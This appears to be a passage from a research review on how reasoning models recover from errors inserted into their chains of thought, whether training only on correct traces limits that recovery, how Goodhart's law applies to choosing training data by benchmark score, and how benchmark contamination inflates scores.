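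Recovery from naturally occurring mistakes also varies. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary chat models on traces that contain at least one detected failure. Reasoning models reached the right answer two to three times as often as chat models did on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, and about equally often on a mixed set of visual mathematics problems. Chat models recovered more often on a test of logical pattern-matching. These comparisons are not controlled, since the two kinds of model may make mistakes of different severity. Anyone reporting a recovery rate should still describe the mistakes the model was recovering from.

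### Which models the results cover

Most of this evidence comes from open models released in 2025 or earlier. The newest closed models in the main experiments are GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which Aravindan and Kejriwal could test because they put the faulty steps in the prompt. Li and Goyal's test requires writing directly into the model's reasoning trace, which the developers of the leading closed models do not let outsiders do.

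Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran what seems to be the closest published test on a 2026 model, in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* They altered traces by four open models, including Kimi K2.5, and asked the models whether anyone had tampered with the traces. Even with this warning, the models usually did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. In preliminary runs without it, they did no better than chance.

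In another test, the researchers told the models what kind of change to look for and asked them to find it. On 200 multiple-choice questions, the models picked out an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, depending on the model. They almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. When Napa and colleagues inserted a sentence that was related to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, the models did worse than chance at detecting a change.

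Detecting an edit to a reasoning trace is different from recovering from it. A model can return to the question without reporting the edit, or report the edit and still give a wrong answer. The results fit Yang's finding that models can recognise irrelevant reasoning when asked about it but often don't act on this unprompted. They provide little evidence of how often Kimi K2.5 would reach the right answer after a distraction.

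*TuringSpace* (2026) looks at how newer models handle their own mistakes rather than inserted text. It examines 293 failed attempts at interactive visual puzzles by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models. The models replaced their wrong belief with the correct one in only 6.5% of these attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. In 19.8%, they worked out most or all of the correct solution but usually went back to their first idea. The sample leaves out every attempt in which a model corrected itself in time, so it can't give a recovery rate. But it does show that recent models can still hold on to a wrong idea after finding good reasons to drop it.

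As of December 2026, no published test appears to measure how often the latest frontier models recover from distractions inserted into their traces. The 33.4% for AM-Thinking-32B and the near-perfect scores for QwQ-32B come from 2025 models, and neither is a safe guide to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The developers of the newer models could run Li and Goyal's test themselves, since they can write into the traces.

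## Does training only on correct traces leave recovery untaught?

Many developers keep only traces that end in the right answer. A model that imitates these traces gets little practice at recovering when its reasoning goes wrong. After a distraction, it may fail because none of its training examples showed how to continue from there.

Li and Goyal suggest this explanation, hypothesising that SFT teaches a model "what correct reasoning looks like", while RL also exposes it to failed attempts. They leave the question to future work. The idea is much older and comes from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn by copying an expert's actions.

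### How small errors grow

Ordinary training methods assume that a system will meet the same kinds of situation in use as it did in training. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that this assumption fails when the system's own actions affect what it meets next. For example, a program that learns to steer by copying a good driver gets nearly all its examples from the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the edge, it has few examples to go on and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it trained on.

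Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

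$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the extra cost is at most 10. The learner has roughly a 10% chance of making a mistake somewhere in 100 steps, and at worst one mistake could spoil all 100. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be 0.1.

Costs really can grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and the expected number of mistakes is

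$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

For the same values, this comes to 4.7 mistakes. Doubling the length of the sequence raises it to 17.7, nearly four times as many.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The expert labels every situation the learner reaches with the right action, the learner trains again on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats. If the learner ends up disagreeing with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the learner itself meets, the bound becomes

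$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u=1$, the extra cost in the same example is at most 0.1 instead of 10.

This improvement requires an expert that can recover within a few steps. Otherwise $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The expert must also label situations that only a learner would get into, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The learner must then be accurate in those situations, which may be harder than the expert's. If its error rate there were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the bound would be 10 again. DAgger's guarantee also includes a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task, so the bound of 0.1 is idealised.

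### How far the analogy goes

For a reasoning model, the situation is the question plus the trace so far, and the action is the next token. SFT fits the theory well in one respect, because the model is trained only on text from its examples.

A trace with a correct final answer may still contain mistakes. The DeepSeek-R1 trace in which the model writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the original equation would pass the filter if its final answer was correct, and a student model could learn from it how to abandon a bad approach. But such a trace only shows recovery from the kinds of mistakes the teacher model makes while working on the right question. It is unlikely to include a sudden switch to carbon dating in the middle of an algebra problem.

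The numbers in the bound don't carry over either. A token that differs from the teacher's is often just another way to say the same thing, and a benchmark scores only the final answer. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, an error rate of 0.001 gives a bound of 100,000 mistakes, which is ten times the number of tokens, so the bound is useless at that length.

The condition that an expert can recover is more plausible. A good reasoner could return to the question in the prompt at any point, so practice on the model's own text should help. Qwen3-1.7B, which the Qwen team trained partly on its own responses, recovered more often than any other model Li and Goyal tested. But OpenThinker3-1.5B reached a 95.2% recovery rate after only SFT on traces by QwQ-32B. A model trained to imitate a teacher can evidently recover very well, although Guha and colleagues had not removed traces with wrong answers from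 this model's training data.

*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu et al., 2026) tested a method similar to DAgger on a 9-billion-parameter model that uses tools. The model had to work out which ingredients a chemist could use to make a given molecule, and it solved 12% of 100 test problems before fine-tuning. Training on 500 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, left the score at 12%. In another version, the smaller model attempted the problems itself while GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each step and replaced the bad ones. Training on those corrected runs raised the score to 30%.

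Ye, Lu and colleagues suggest that the teacher's own runs rarely reached the failure states that the student later got into. Judging by their other results, though, the improvement from training on corrected runs probably came more from the detailed task guide given to the reviewer than from practice at recovery. Without the guide, training on corrected runs gave a score of only 11%. The reviewer also replaced each bad step before the system carried it out, so the training data included neither the mistake nor its consequences. DAgger would have let the mistake happen and then shown the student what to do.

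### What students pick up from their teachers

In their teacher experiment, Li and Goyal measured recovery directly. They chose three teachers with similar mathematics scores, between 80.5% and 82.6%, but different recovery rates: 33.4% for AM-Thinking-32B, 71.8% for Qwen3-32B and 79.7% for QwQ-32B. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on correct traces from one teacher at a time.

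The students of all three teachers had similar scores on MATH-500, but those of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often at every size ($p\le 0.005$), though at the two smaller sizes this held only after update 300. The gap appeared regardless of where in the trace the distraction came. At the smaller sizes, the students of all three teachers had similar guidability. The 7-billion-parameter students failed too few questions for Li and Goyal to measure it.

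Keeping only correct traces evidently did not remove the weakness. A developer would have had no reason to avoid AM-Thinking-32B as a teacher, since it had the highest benchmark average of the three and its students scored as well as those of the other two.

But the experiment also counts against the simplest version of the imitation argument. All the students learned only from correct traces, so that restriction can't explain why some recovered better than others, though it could still explain a weakness they share. The FULL-8K model, which had the same base model and training data as QwQ-32B's 3-billion-parameter student, recovered at most about half the time, far less often than QwQ-32B itself. Too little training could also explain this weakness. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from the same teacher with half the parameters and 150 times as many examples, did much better, though on a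 different set of questions.

Li and Goyal conclude that the vulnerability lies in the "reasoning style, not in the correctness of individual solutions". They infer this because all the traces were correct, so something else must have differed. They also describe the training data as containing "no errors", which a check of the final answer can't establish. One teacher's traces may contain more wrong turns than another's, or more successful recoveries from them. If QwQ-32B's traces include more real corrections, they differ in substance as well as style, and its students had more practice at recovery, as the imitation argument would predict.

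Trace length could also contribute, because a student that has learned to write longer traces faces longer distractions and has less room to recover from them. The choice of questions is a less likely cause, because all three teachers solve at least 97.5% of MATH-500 and probably answered almost the same training questions correctly.

The evidence that students inherit their teacher's recovery rate is fairly thin because only one teacher was weak. If student and teacher recovery rates were unrelated, AM-Thinking-32B's students would still come last one time in three. The result held at three model sizes, which makes a fluke in training unlikely, but all three sizes learned from the same teachers.

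Researchers could test the style explanation by rewriting AM-Thinking-32B's traces in QwQ-32B's style, keeping every step, and checking whether new students trained on them recover better. Wording alone may matter, since paraphrases with fewer expressions of doubt lowered accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could also compare students trained on traces from the two teachers that are matched for the number of mistakes they correct. RL after SFT closed the gap, so the weakness isn't permanent, whatever its cause.

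### Do wrong traces teach anything extra?

If correct traces leave something out, incorrect ones might supply it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report evidence for this in *Hint Tuning*, whose main aim was to make reasoning models write less. They had the model they intended to train write a trace for each of the 1,000 questions in the s1 dataset. They then gave a weaker model longer and longer portions of each trace until it could answer the question, and kept only that portion for training. If the weaker model never succeeded, they kept the whole trace.

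Only 421 of the 1,000 traces were correct. Fan and colleagues compared training on all of them with training on the correct ones alone, using AIME 2025 and another mathematics competition, HMMT 2025:

| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| The 421 correct traces | 43.3 | 33.3 |

Fan and colleagues argue that models can still learn useful habits from traces with wrong answers, such as breaking a problem down, checking intermediate results and correcting mistakes. This is plausible, but the set of correct traces was also less than half the size of the full set. Its traces varied much less in length, with a standard deviation of about 8,300 tokens against 36,300 for the full set, because the filter removed many long attempts at hard questions. Training on an equally large random sample of 421 traces would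 have separated the effect of size from that of correctness. When Guha and colleagues compared equal numbers of mathematics traces, checking the answers did not help.

The results are also noisy. Each exam has 30 questions, and every score in the comparison corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, which suggests one attempt per question. On AIME, the scores are 15 correct answers and 13. Over both exams, the totals are 31 and 23 out of 60. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

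A larger set of attempts gives a different result. The scores without fine-tuning closely match those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and Fan and colleagues' main results for that model average 16 attempts per question. In those results, training on all 1,000 traces gave 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. The HMMT score is no better than the 33.3% from training on the correct traces alone. On AIME, both kinds of fine-tuning lowered the model's score, so the comparison shows only which lowered it less.

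The difference in size deserves particular attention because of a result by Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. The capacity gap is the idea that a small student may learn less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one. Earlier researchers had tested this using only questions that both teachers could solve. Kajitsuka and colleagues measured the cost of that filter on 15 reasoning tasks, averaging over students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters:

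| Teacher | Training examples removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.7% | −3.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 7.0% | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.7% | −3.6 |

Every trace had a correct answer with or without the filter, so a shortage of wrong traces can't explain the losses. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute them to having less training data. Their clearest example is a task of completing a sequence of brackets. The 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 training questions and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. The accuracy of the two teachers' students differed by 18.5 points on average. When both groups learned from the same 44 questions, the difference shrank to 3.25 points.

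Loss of data may not be the only cause. The filter removed questions that one of the teachers got wrong, which are probably harder than average, and Kajitsuka and colleagues did not try removing the same number at random. Most of their results also come from single training runs. Still, if removing 5% to 13% of the examples can lower scores by 2 to 4 points when every trace is correct, wrong traces may not explain the whole advantage in Fan and colleagues' experiment, where the filter removed 58%.

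### Better answers, worse steps

A correct final answer is also weak evidence about the steps that led to it. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's traces for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 1,273 test questions. For one trace per question, they had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step given only that step, the question and the correct answer. They instructed it to ignore tone and look only for factual errors. The error rates exclude the roughly 9% of steps it marked as uncertain.

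Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% for single answers, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when the model gave its most common answer out of 64 attempts. But the share of steps with factual errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, even though the teacher's rate was 17.3%. The average trace went from 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 false ones to about 3.2 of each.

The exact error rates depend on the judge, but the increase seems solid. It was also at least 7.7 points with two other judge models. A clinical expert checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and marked as wrong 27.4% of those written before fine-tuning and 40.7% of those written after.

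Selecting traces by their answers would not have solved the problem. On the 784 questions that the model got right both before and after fine-tuning, the share of false steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If a developer trained another model on the fine-tuned model's traces for these questions, every answer would be right but more than a third of the steps would be false. The new model might get much more practice at continuing past errors than at correcting them.

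Backtracking rose slightly after fine-tuning, from 6.8% to 8.2% of steps. However, the error rate in steps where the model corrected or reconsidered something also rose, by at least 15 points. The size of that increase is uncertain because the other two judges agreed least often on these steps. Even so, it suggests that a student can copy a teacher's habit of reconsidering without getting better at it.

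The pattern does not hold everywhere. In school mathematics, the error rate rose only from 6.7% to 11.3%, and on school science questions it fell slightly. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved in both accuracy and step quality on the medical questions. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the reasoning unchecked and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's manner but lacks the expert's knowledge. Medical diagnosis fits this description better than the competition mathematics used in most recovery tests.

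Jiang and colleagues' method does not test recovery either. The judge evaluates each step separately, so a mistake still counts as an error even if the model corrects it two sentences later. A model that makes mistakes and corrects them could therefore look worse than one that makes none.

### A direct test

Of these experiments, only Li and Goyal's comparison of teachers measures recovery from inserted text. Fan and colleagues measure solo accuracy, as do Kajitsuka and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues measure both solo accuracy and the factual quality of individual steps, and Ye, Lu and colleagues measure success at tasks with tools. Training only on correct traces may well limit recovery, but none of these studies compares the recovery of models trained with and without incorrect traces.

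Such a comparison would need one teacher, one set of questions and equal numbers of traces of similar length. One group of students would train on correct traces that go straight to the answer, another on correct traces in which the teacher makes a mistake and repairs it, and a third on traces that end in a wrong answer. If the students trained on repairs recovered best, removing traces with wrong final answers would be fairly harmless as long as traces with repairs were kept. Developers would then have more reason to worry about filters that favour clean, fluent traces, such as the perplexity filter that Ji and colleagues used for AM-Thinking-32B.

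## Is this an instance of Goodhart's law?

Developers tend to keep a filter if it raises benchmark scores. Li and Goyal warn against "over-optimizing" benchmarks, which implies that pursuing higher scores itself damages recovery. That would be a case of Goodhart's law. Alternatively, scores and recovery may never have been closely linked, so choosing filters by score leaves recovery to chance.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give a more exact definition in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, where a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

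This definition requires the measure and the goal to be related in the first place. Benchmark accuracy is clearly related to general reasoning ability, but its link to recoverability is doubtful, since the two were only weakly correlated in most of Li and Goyal's tests. The law therefore fits more easily if the developer's goal is good reasoning as a whole, including recovery, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

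### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants, and data filtering could involve any of them.

In the regressional variant, a developer who selects for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose that the measured score is $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the true quality and $\xi$ is independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. The expected quality of a candidate that scores $m$ is then

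$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\mathbb{E}[G]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,(m-\mathbb{E}[M]).$$

In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment with Greek traces, changing the random seed made scores vary with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. If the true differences between recipes had a standard deviation of 2 points, they would account for about 17% of the variance in scores. We would then expect a recipe that scored 6 points above average to be only about 1 point better than average.

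In the extremal variant, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Guha and colleagues used response length as a sign of difficulty, which may work for most questions. But a filter that took only the longest responses might mostly find badly worded questions, or traces that keep repeating themselves.

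The causal variant requires a developer to alter the data, not just select from it. The second version of LIMO scored traces partly by keywords. If a developer inserted the word "Wait" into traces to raise their keyword scores, the scores would no longer indicate how much real checking the traces contained.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, someone whose aims differ from those of the metric's users optimizes for the metric. For example, a company that sells training data might know that its customers compare datasets by AIME scores and tune its product for AIME at the expense of everything else.

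*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online commentary on an earlier version of this scheme, objects that including the regressional variant makes any definition very broad. The objection is fair, because almost every choice based on an imperfect measure would then count, and developers would learn only that the option they chose is probably a little overrated. If filtering makes recovery worse, noise alone cannot be the cause.

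### Benign, weak and strong cases

Optimising a proxy may still help even as the proxy becomes less informative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider how a goal changes as candidates are selected ever more strictly on a proxy. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the remaining candidates, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below a limit that is lower than its maximum. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum.

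The outcome depends heavily on how often the gap $\xi$ between proxy and goal takes extreme values. A normal distribution has a light tail, so a value more than six standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in a billion draws. A power law has a heavy tail, so extreme values are much more common. If the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$, a value above 6 turns up once in 216 draws and a value above 12 once in 1,728.

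Suppose a recipe gets an extremely high score. If the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, the most likely explanation is some real quality and some luck, so stricter selection keeps improving the goal. If the goal has a light tail and the gap has a heavy one, the most likely explanation is an enormous gap, so stricter selection mostly finds recipes with misleading scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how strictly a developer can safely filter when the gap between proxy and goal is independent of the goal. If the gap is normally distributed, a proxy whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 remains useful, by their approximation, until the developer keeps fewer than about one candidate in 50 billion. If the gap follows a power law, they advise against keeping fewer than the top 14% with the same proxy.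 By the same rule, keeping only the best of 20 candidates would require a correlation of nearly 0.999.

The outcome depends on more than the gap's tail, because the gap may also depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the gap follows a power law and tends to be large when the goal is small. In their example, the goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the power law has a lighter tail.

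Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong case is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They are concerned about loss of control over general-purpose AI. Their argument is weaker for data filtering because benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, developers compare a limited number of candidates, and they can measure recovery after each choice. Developers would need to measure the gap across many recipes to know which case applies.

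### Choosing the best of 20

Data filtering can be treated as a contest. A developer tries $n$ data recipes or checkpoints, each with a benchmark score $S$ and a recoverability $R$, and keeps the one with the highest $S$. If $S$ and $R$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the winner's expected recoverability is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{winner}}]=\mu_R+\rho\,\sigma_R\,e_n.$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of recoverability among the candidates, and $e_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates, $e_n$ is about 1.87.

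In this invented example, twenty recipes have an average score of 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so the top-scoring recipe's expected score is 65.6%. The recipes' average recoverability is also 60%, and the developer considers anything below 45% unacceptable.

| Correlation of $S$ and $R$ | Standard deviation of $R$ | Winner's expected $R$ | Chance that it is below 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
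| 0 | 15 points | 60.0% | 16% |
| 0 | 5 points | 60.0% | 0.1% |
| −0.3 | 15 points | 51.6% | 32% |
| −0.3 | 5 points | 57.2% | 0.6% |

If scores and recoverability are uncorrelated, choosing by score doesn't change expected recoverability, so the risk comes entirely from the spread in recoverability. With a correlation of −0.3, expected recoverability falls by 0.56 standard deviations. In this example, though, a wide spread with no correlation is far more dangerous than a narrow spread with a negative correlation.

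With no correlation, the expected loss is zero regardless of the number of recipes. With 1,000 recipes instead of 20, $e_n$ rises to 3.24, and a correlation of −0.3 would lower expected recoverability by 0.97 standard deviations.

Lower recoverability also doesn't necessarily make the winner a bad choice. When the correlation is −0.3, the winner gains 1.87 standard deviations in benchmark score and loses 0.56 in recoverability, so the developer is worse off overall only if a standard deviation of recoverability matters more than 3.3 times as much as a standard deviation of benchmark score.

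### Over-optimisation, underspecification or overfitting?

Three problems could leave a developer with a high-scoring but fragile model. With over-optimisation, pushing the score up lowers recoverability. With underspecification, models with the same score can differ in recoverability. With ordinary overfitting, the score overstates how well the model does on new questions of the same kind.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such models as equivalent, but they may behave very differently in use. The characteristic sign of underspecification is this variation between models. If the training data instead rewarded a bad shortcut, every model would tend to learn it and fail in the same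 way. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models are a clear case of underspecification.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model improves on its training examples but not on others from the same task, whereas an over-optimised model really improves at the proxy, but the proxy doesn't quite match what the developer wanted. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Comparing what each diagnosis predicts is therefore more useful than arguing about the label.

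| Diagnosis | Score on new questions | Average recovery as selection on score becomes stricter | Recovery among models with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Falls, perhaps after rising at first | Need not vary much |
| Underspecification | Holds up | Stays about the same | Varies widely |
| Overfitting | Lags behind the score on familiar questions | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

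There is little evidence that overfitting explains the fragile models' behaviour. If it did, their scores should drop the most on a newer exam. The 15 models that Li and Goyal tested scored an average of 9.6 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, but AM-Thinking-32B lost only 2.5, the smallest drop. LIMO-32B lost 14.1, but R1-Llama-8B lost 15.8 and still recovered from 81.4% of distractions. This is a rough check, because each exam has only 30 questions and AM-Thinking-32B was released after the 2025 exam.

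The filtering experiment fits underspecification best, because its main result was that recovery varied widely among checkpoints with similar scores. Over-optimisation would lower average recovery as scores rise, so Li and Goyal claim more than this result supports when they use the word "over-optimizing". Short training may have caused the variation, but a developer choosing among those checkpoints by score would face the same uncertainty whatever the cause.

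Li and Goyal's reinforcement learning experiment is evidence against a built-in conflict between scores and recovery. The training rewarded correct final answers, which benchmarks also count, and both scores and recovery improved. This result doesn't rule out over-optimisation later, since recovery could rise at first and then fall.

Supporters of the Goodhart reading can still reasonably reply that a developer who chooses by score alone has no reason to preserve recovery. If a new filter raises the score by half a point and lowers recoverability by ten, the developer will keep it without noticing the loss, and may do the same with the next filter. Underspecification makes this easier because many models have equally good scores, and the developer's choices can drift among them.

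But having no reason to preserve recovery would not alone make it decline steadily. The changes that raise scores must also lower recovery more often than they raise it. Otherwise, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out over many choices. A filter for fluent traces could plausibly lower recovery in this way, but Li and Goyal did not test such a filter by itself.

### What would establish over-optimisation?

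Evidence of over-optimisation would have to show how recovery changes as developers select more strongly on the score. The precedent for this kind of test is Gao and colleagues' work on reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's answers. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of human judges, then trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies.

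In one method, called best-of-$n$, a language model wrote $n$ answers and the researchers kept the one that the proxy rated highest. In the other, they trained the language model on the proxy's ratings with reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how far the model's outputs have moved from their starting distribution. The gold score followed these curves:

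$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. With best-of-$n$, the gold score rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$, then falls, returning to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000, so it is unlikely that they just fitted a convenient curve.

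The decline matters because regressional error alone would not cause it under the usual assumption of independent normal noise. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the model's answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on.

In a comparable test of filtering, researchers would rank a large pool of examples by one filter, then draw 600 examples each from the whole pool, its top half, its top fifth and its top twentieth. They would train several models on each set for the same number of updates, then measure recovery and accuracy on new questions. Over-optimisation would be the better diagnosis if accuracy kept rising with stricter filtering while average recovery fell, and underspecification would be better if recovery stayed level on average but varied more.

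Researchers could also apply the best-of-$n$ idea to models they have already trained. They would draw $n$ models at random, pick the one with the highest score, record its recovery rate, and average over all possible draws. Li and Goyal's published mathematics scores give these results:

| Models compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average recovery | Winner's average recovery, leaving out AM-Thinking-32B |
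|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.4 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 82.1 | 50.2 | 83.8 |
| All | 82.6 | 33.4 | 87.8 |

Across all 15 models, the results look like severe over-optimisation, but removing AM-Thinking-32B alone reverses the trend, so that stricter selection improves recovery. The models also come from different developers with different methods. Researchers would need about 85 independently trained models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.3 between score and recovery.

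The diagnosis affects what developers should do. They should filter less if stricter filtering steadily lowers recovery, but if recovery is merely underspecified, they can keep the filter and test a few of the best candidates. In the invented example with no correlation and a standard deviation of 15 points, choosing the recipe that recovers best from the five highest-scoring ones lowers the benchmark score by about 2 points on average, but raises expected recoverability from 60% to about 77%. With a correlation of −0.3, the same procedure would still raise it from about 52% to 71%.

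## How test suites become targets, and what accuracy leaves out

A developer who keeps whatever data raises a benchmark score will tend to collect data that resembles the benchmark. Ye and colleagues, for example, drew some of LIMO's problems from past AIME exams and then tested the model on AIME 2024. A high AIME score is weaker evidence of general mathematical ability when the model has trained on the same kind of question. This practice isn't improper, though, and they also reported gains on other benchmarks.

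### A fresh copy of an old test

Writing a new version of a benchmark is one way to find out whether the original has leaked into training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had people write new problems after reading three of the old ones, without help from language models. The 1,205 problems that passed their checks became GSM1k.

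The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and a new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

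The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models dropped at almost every size, while the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families dropped less. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, hardly dropped. At 80% accuracy, chance could produce a gap of about 3 points between two sets of this size, so a pattern across a family is better evidence than one model's result. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised the old ones.

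Leaked questions explain only part of this drop. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, which had one of the largest drops, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

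Zhang and colleagues suggest two other causes. Developers may have collected data similar to the benchmark, or chosen their final checkpoints by benchmark score. Collecting similar data could raise scores much more than choosing checkpoints, which probably has a small effect on a test as large as GSM8K. If 20 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score among them on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems would be only about 2 points too high by luck.

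### Equivalent questions in the training data

GSM1k imitates GSM8K closely, so a model that has learned only that style of problem would do well on both. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call soft contamination, meaning training examples that share little wording with a test question but teach the same solution.

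One example comes from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which means turning a list of lists into a single list. The benchmark's solution keeps a separate list of items still to process. A document in the training data solves the same task with a function that calls itself, so a filter that looks for matching text would miss that document.

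Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3. They took 1% of the data from the earlier stages of training and all of the data from three later stages. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the 0.1% of training examples closest to each test question. A Gemini model then checked a sample of these for matches, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the matches it found.

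They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming. When they ran published decontamination filters on these matches, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. The Olmo team's own method removed 5.8% of the CodeForces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP matches.

The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds, because beginners can solve these exercises and any large collection of Python code will probably include a way to flatten a list. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training example as contamination if it solves a more general task or supplies the key idea. By that standard, a good textbook would count as contamination for the exam at the end of the course. This overlap matters little to someone who wants help with routine programming, but it is a problem when people take the score as evidence that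 a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, including at least 70% of those on grids of four by four or larger. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the increase to the copies. The Olmo team has since corrected the problem.

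The timing of a leak may matter as much as its size. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found, in experiments on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, that models could forget even test examples they had seen 144 times if the training data was more than five times the amount a standard rule recommends for the model's size. *Olmo 3* explains that, for the base model, its developers concentrated on cleaning the data for the later stages, because memorisation seems strongest near the end of training. The model saw the ZebraLogic copies later still, with no long stretch of other training afterwards to make it forget them.

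### Why a held-out half can miss the problem

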